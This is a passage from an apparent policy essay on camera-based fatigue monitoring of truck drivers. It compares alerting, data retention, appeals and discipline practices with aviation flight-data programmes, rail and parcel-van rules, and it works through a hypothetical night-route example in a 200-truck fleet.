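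If the employer also gets the alert, it can send a replacement driver or postpone the delivery. The Australian trucks had their lowest rate of fatigue events once the monitoring centre was also calling the company. But a dispatcher responsible for on-time deliveries has a reason to keep the truck moving, and a supervisor who handles discipline has a reason to start a disciplinary file on the driver. The call should go to someone who can stop the truck and has no part in punishing drivers.

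A fleet can also set up its system to warn only the driver at the first signs of drowsiness and to call the company only after a reviewer confirms that the driver's eyes closed. Drivers then have a chance to pull over before anyone else knows, although cameras are worse at detecting moderate drowsiness than closed eyes.

### What should the system keep, and who should see it?

Saving only events intrudes less, while continuous recording catches what the trigger misses and preserves a driver's uneventful hours.

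Airlines use a third method. *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004), guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, describes recording a chosen value, such as speed on final approach, on every flight, whether or not anything went wrong. A truck could similarly store a drowsiness score every 10 minutes without any video. An eight-hour shift would produce 48 scores, enough to show that a route makes people sleepy before anyone's eyes close. The scores can't show whether the camera misread a face, so the fleet would still need short clips of the events.

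Deleting clips quickly protects drivers' privacy, but keeping them longer lets a driver contest an event and lets a fleet compare one winter with the next. A fleet could keep each clip until the time for an appeal has passed, perhaps 30 days, and keep counts by route and hour, with no names attached, for years. It would suspend deletion after a crash.

Drivers, lawyers and insurers told the American Transportation Research Institute that they preferred to limit footage mainly to safety managers. Even with that limit, drivers should get a copy of every clip held against them. A dispatcher needs to know only that the truck must stop, and a union representative can look for patterns in event counts without seeing anyone's face.

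### Can the data affect pay or insurance?

A fleet with falling crash costs can afford a safety bonus for careful drivers. But a bonus for having few fatigue events pays drivers to hide tiredness. Amazon drivers have put stickers on their van cameras because recorded events can cost them money. If a fleet wants to base a bonus on something a camera measures, seat belt use is a better choice because drivers can control it.

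Insurers could charge safer fleets less, and they would need only fleet totals to do it. If they saw each driver's record, a driver with a bad score might struggle to find work at any company, even if the score came from a bad roster at a previous employer.

### How does a worker contest an alert, and must the firm act on it?

Drivers should be able to appeal an event even after a reviewer has checked the clip, because reviewers make mistakes and some drivers attract far more false alarms than others. A fair appeal would give the driver the clip and the threshold that applied that day, and someone other than the first reviewer would decide. The event would not count against the driver in the meantime. A 200-truck fleet might have about 155 confirmed fatigue events in three months. If drivers contested a fifth of them and each appeal took 15 minutes, the appeals would take about eight hours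 in total. The fleet should also publish how many events it overturns.

Employers have reasons to resist a duty to act on every reading. Many readings are wrong, managers need room for judgement, and a company that fears breaking the duty may choose not to collect the data. Without any duty, however, records about drivers accumulate while their schedules stay the same. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Catching Driver Fatigue Is One Thing* (2026), an article sponsored by the camera company Lytx, reports that many fleets have not decided what to do after they detect fatigue. A reasonable compromise would be to require a written response from a named manager when events on a route pass a set level. The manager would have to change something or explain why not.

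### How airlines do it

Flight-data programmes are the best existing model for monitoring people without punishing them. Airliners already carried recorders for crash investigators, and airlines began analysing data from ordinary flights too. US airlines call this flight operational quality assurance.

According to the FAA guidance, staff collect the data every 3 to 20 days, or the aircraft sends it wirelessly. Software then looks for events, such as a descent faster than 1,000 feet a minute on approach or a bank steeper than 45 degrees. A team that includes pilots checks whether each event is real. For instance, an aircraft that seems to have drifted off its approach path may have been switching to a parallel runway.

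The software hides anything that could link the data to a particular flight, date or crew. Only a person called the gatekeeper can restore the link, and only for a limited time. The gatekeeper is normally a working captain chosen by the pilots' union. If the team wants to ask a crew why it descended so fast, the gatekeeper has to approve the contact and usually makes it. The team usually doesn't need names, because the FAA found totals across many flights more useful than single flights for finding the causes of recurring problems. If every crew descends steeply at one airport, the airline can change the procedure or the training for that airport.

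In aviation, federal rules and employer commitments can limit the use of monitoring data to punish workers. Under FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001), the regulator may not use data from an approved programme against an airline or its staff, except for criminal or deliberate acts. Airlines and pilots' associations had said they would stop taking part without such a rule. The rule does not bind employers, so a union agreement or written company policy has to rule out discipline. *How to Start a Flight Data Monitoring (FDM) Program*, from the business aviation association NBAA, lists cases that companies may exclude from protection, including alcohol, drugs, intentional disregard for safety and accident investigations.

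The protection also depends on the airline correcting the problems it finds in the data, and the FAA can withdraw its approval if the airline fails to do so. A trucking regulator could likewise offer to protect a carrier's data as long as the carrier fixes the problems it finds.

#### Does it work?

An early comparison, Aviation Today's *Air Safety and the Coefficient of Fiction* (2000), reported lower accident rates at airlines with flight-data programmes than at US airlines, none of which had such a programme during the period it covered. The airlines with programmes were foreign and may have been safer for other reasons, so the comparison has the same selection problem as Samsara's crash figures.

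*Perceptions and Efficacy of Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) Programs* (Lowe, Pfleiderer and Chidester, 2012) reports a closer test of the method on the FAA's own small fleet. The study followed 5,194 flights by Learjet 60 aircraft between 2006 and 2010 and counted two kinds of event, descending too fast near the ground and flying too fast below 10,000 feet. Pilots got quarterly reports on the fleet's events, with an explanation of the risk and advice on avoiding it. Nobody identified or disciplined individual pilots.

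Both kinds of event became less common. Lowe and colleagues studied 20 reports, 11 on descents and 9 on speed, and found that events fell by a statistically significant amount after seven and rose significantly after none. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 20. But the study had no comparison fleet, and the reports tended to follow quarters in which events had risen, so some improvement would probably have happened anyway. The statistical model was designed to allow for this. The events are also proxies, and the researchers worked for the agency whose programme they were judging. Even so, the result is good evidence that feedback can change professional behaviour without naming or penalising anyone.

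The pilots' protections were extremely strong, but they did not remove the fear of punishment. Of 83 pilots who answered a survey, 46 percent worried that the company would use the data for discipline. Many also worried about lawsuits, with better reason, because the FAA cannot stop a court from ordering an airline to hand over its data. In the 1990s, two US federal courts reached different conclusions about whether airlines had to do so.

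Air traffic controllers were monitored without such protections. Software meant to reduce errors alerted managers whenever aircraft came too close together, and managers routinely used it to discipline controllers, who called it the "snitch patch".

#### Why a small trucking firm may be unable to copy this

Participation is still voluntary in the United States. Lowe and colleagues cite a 2010 government finding that only 17 percent of smaller airlines had a programme. A typical programme needs a manager, at least one analyst and a team of experienced pilots.

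Mid-State Systems, whose truck caused the crash at Etna, had 33 tractors, 21 drivers and one owner, according to the NTSB. It had no formal fatigue policy, and it did not formally record the conversation when it counselled the driver over an hours violation. A company like that has no analyst to spare and often no union to choose a gatekeeper.

Removing names doesn't work at that size either. If only one driver takes the night run to Pennsylvania, an event at 4 a.m. on that road identifies the driver. The firm also can't tell whether the driver or the schedule is causing the fatigue. If a tiring route produces six fatigue events in three months, all six belong to the same driver, so the data look the same as they would if that driver slept badly.

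Several small firms could share a gatekeeper, perhaps through a trade association. The camera vendor already reviews the clips and could hold the names, but the carrier pays the vendor and could ask for them. Drivers would need a written guarantee that the carrier would not get their names. The firms would also have to pool their counts to see any pattern.

Monitoring is also harder to keep anonymous in trucking, whatever the fleet's size. An airline can analyse a steep descent a week later, but a driver who is falling asleep needs a call immediately, and the caller has to know which truck it is. A fleet can use the driver's name to stop the trip and then delete the name from the stored record.

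### Locomotives and parcel vans

US rules for passenger trains are almost the opposite of aviation's, because the recordings identify the crew. Federal Railroad Administration's *Locomotive Image and Audio Recording Devices for Passenger Trains* (2023) requires cameras facing into and out of the cab of the lead locomotive. The cameras must record whenever the locomotive moves, and the current regulation applies from October 12, 2027 (eCFR's *Locomotive image and audio recording devices*). Investigators can use the footage to examine accidents and violations of safety law (Department of Transportation, 2023). The 2015 statute behind the rule also lets railways use the recordings to check whether crews follow operating rules, but not to retaliate against them.

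The main strength of this approach is that the evidence should survive a crash, unlike the camera data from the Highland bus. The Department of Transportation (2019) proposed storing the last 12 hours of data in crash-resistant memory, as the statute requires. The rule also treats the cameras as safety devices and bans tampering with them (London Reconnections' *US FRA requiring locomotive image & audio recording for passenger trains* (2023)).

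The rule leaves out freight locomotives, although freight railways have widely installed such cameras voluntarily (Federal Railroad Administration, 2023). The limits on using footage of freight crews therefore depend largely on company policy and union agreements. The chair of the NTSB objected to the omission for a different reason, in NTSB's *FRA's Final Rule on Locomotive Recording Devices Is Inadequate* (2023). She wanted the requirement extended to freight trains and to sound recording.

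In US parcel delivery, the Teamsters union has negotiated limits on how UPS monitors its drivers. Their national agreement, which runs until July 2028, stops UPS from dismissing a driver on tracking data alone, unless the driver was dishonest. For any other violation that could lead to dismissal, a manager has to confirm it by direct observation or other evidence. The union also won a ban on driver-facing video in 2023. Amazon's van drivers mostly work for contractors, so they have no comparable agreement with Amazon, which set the system that scores them.

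Having a union does not guarantee such terms. According to the NTSB, Greyhound's union contract guaranteed most drivers eight or nine hours off between runs and stopped the company from using records more than 24 months old when deciding a penalty, except in cases involving speeding or other safety matters. The contract did not describe how Greyhound could use the cameras for coaching or discipline.

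### Should a camera lead to discipline?

After the Highland crash, the NTSB criticized Greyhound for having no progressive discipline policy. Under such a policy, penalties for repeated faults rise from a documented verbal warning to a written warning, then to suspension and dismissal.

The NTSB had good reasons. Between 2019 and 2021 Greyhound wrote up the Highland driver nine times for speeding. It threatened dismissal in several of the written warnings but kept sending the driver out. Passengers had no way to judge the driver themselves. A fixed series of disciplinary steps also protects drivers, because a manager can't ignore one person's violations and fire another for the same thing.

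Unions worry about drivers who are exhausted and, like most of the London bus drivers in Unite's survey, afraid to admit it. If a camera reports these drivers anyway, they have a reason to stop it from detecting their fatigue. Punishing them also doesn't shorten the shifts that tire them.

The two sides disagree more about sleepiness than about speeding, but the NTSB's recommendation puts both in one policy. In a letter to Greyhound, the NTSB (2025) asked the company to build recorded events into its "safety and disciplinary policies", and listed fatigued driving alongside thresholds for dismissal. A manager could reasonably read this as permission to discipline a driver for yawning.

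A rule could serve both sides by separating conduct from condition:

- Speeding, phone use and unfastened belts lead to coaching and then to progressive discipline, but only for events that a reviewer has confirmed and the driver has had a chance to contest.
- A fatigue event, or a driver's own report of being tired, leads to a paid stop and a look at the schedule, never to a penalty.
- A driver who refuses an instruction to stop, or deliberately covers the lens, loses the protection. So does a manager who orders a tired driver to continue.

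Pay matters because a driver can lose money without any formal discipline. At 60 cents a mile, a driver who stops 300 miles early loses $180.

Responsibility for fatigue is not always clear. The NTSB saw the Highland driver's unused hotel room partly as a failure of personal responsibility. Another driver might arrive exhausted every Monday after a weekend job. The company can take such a driver off night work without treating it as a punishment, and ask a doctor to check for sleep apnoea. It also has to stop supervisors from checking fatigue clips for phone use, or drivers will soon see every fatigue alert as a threat.

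No study has compared protected reporting with discipline in trucking. The closest evidence is a 2009 study, cited by the NTSB, that followed two carriers as they introduced fatigue management programmes covering training, schedules and sleep disorders. Drivers slept longer and better and reported fewer close calls, and one carrier's crash rate fell. That supports treating fatigue as a problem of sleep and scheduling, though two carriers are a small sample.

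### One night route in a fleet of 200 trucks

Suppose a fleet has 200 trucks, each with one regular driver who drives 500 hours in three months. Ten of the trucks run the same route every weeknight from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. They account for 5,000 of the fleet's 100,000 driving hours.

Reviewers confirm 60 fatigue events on the night route, or 12 per 1,000 hours, and 95 everywhere else, or 1 per 1,000 hours. If the cameras give a false alarm every 10 hours and reviewers reject 99 percent of them, reviewers would still confirm 1 false alarm per 1,000 hours. The other 190 trucks may therefore have almost no real fatigue events, while about 55 of the 60 on the night route would be real. Of the 60 events on the night route, 45 happen after 3 a.m.

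Suppose the company coaches any driver with three or more events. If events fall at random among the drivers on each kind of work, it would coach about nine of the ten night drivers, plus about three others, mostly because of chance false alarms. Assume that coaching prevents 25% of the real events, about the reduction in risky driving it seems to have achieved in Bell and colleagues' trial. That is generous, because coaching can't make a driver alert at 5 a.m. About eight of the ten night drivers would still have three or more events in the next quarter, and under progressive discipline they would get written warnings.

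If the company's rule is to check the roster first, it treats the same problem in ten drivers as a sign of a problem with the route. It moves the departure to 7 p.m. so that the trucks arrive at 3 a.m. If the events depend on the time of night, this change eliminates the 45 that occurred after 3 a.m. and adds about two in the extra evening hours, all probably false.

| Night route, three months | Before | After coaching | After the earlier departure |
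|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed fatigue events | 60 | 46 | 17 |
| Events per 1,000 hours | 12 | 9.2 | 3.4 |
| Drivers with three or more events | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

The company now has two drivers to talk to instead of nine. A private conversation or a medical check makes more sense for these two because the schedule no longer explains as much.

Leaving earlier could also fail. Every truck left at 10 p.m., so the hours after 3 a.m. were also the last hours of the shift. If drivers get sleepy because they have been driving for five hours, leaving earlier will change nothing, and the company should swap drivers halfway instead. It can test this by having only five of the trucks leave earlier. If the time of night is the cause, those five should have about 8 events in three months, compared with 30 for the five that still leave at 10 p.m.

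The roster change costs more than coaching. If the customer has to pay someone $30 an hour to open the warehouse three hours earlier, the change would cost about $5,600 over 62 nights, or $9 a trip. Drivers would lose their evenings at home, so they should have a say in the new times. Coaching nine people takes about nine hours of a supervisor's time and nobody else has to agree to it, which helps explain why companies tend to choose it.

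Starting with the roster is the wrong rule when the events follow a person. If one driver has 20 events spread over several day routes while colleagues on those routes have none, the company should ask about that driver's sleep and health. To tell whether events follow the roster or the driver, it can compare the event rates of relief drivers and regulars on the night route. Only that check needs names, and a gatekeeper could do it.

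### What to ask before fitting a system

Jennifer Bell, who led the controlled trial of lights and coaching, advised employers to tell everyone affected before a rollout and to reinforce existing safety policies instead of introducing new ones, according to Olsavsky and Pratt (2015), in *NIOSH Co-hosts Motor Vehicle Safety Webinar*. The NTSB also wants Greyhound to check whether new safety technology keeps working after it adopts it. Before anyone drills a hole in a dashboard, an employer should be able to get answers from the vendor, and a union or regulator from the employer, to these questions:

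1. How many false alarms does the system give per hour, and how many real events does it miss, in this fleet's vehicles and with its own workers?
2. Who gets the call at three in the morning, and can that person stop the work without cutting the worker's pay?
3. What does the system store, who can see it, and when does each kind of record disappear?
4. Which events can lead to discipline or lost pay, and does a written rule protect workers who report that they are tired?
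5. How does a worker get the clip and contest it, and how often do appeals succeed?
6. What number of events on one route, shift or task forces a manager to review the schedule or equipment and answer in writing?
7. Where is the published evaluation that counts injuries and crashes, including those of workers who left, against a comparison group?

Few vendors, if any, could answer the last question today, and a fleet of 200 trucks drives too few miles to answer it from its own data. A regulator or trade association would have to pool results from many fleets that install the system in stages, keep the thresholds fixed and agree in advance to publish the injury figures even if they do not improve.
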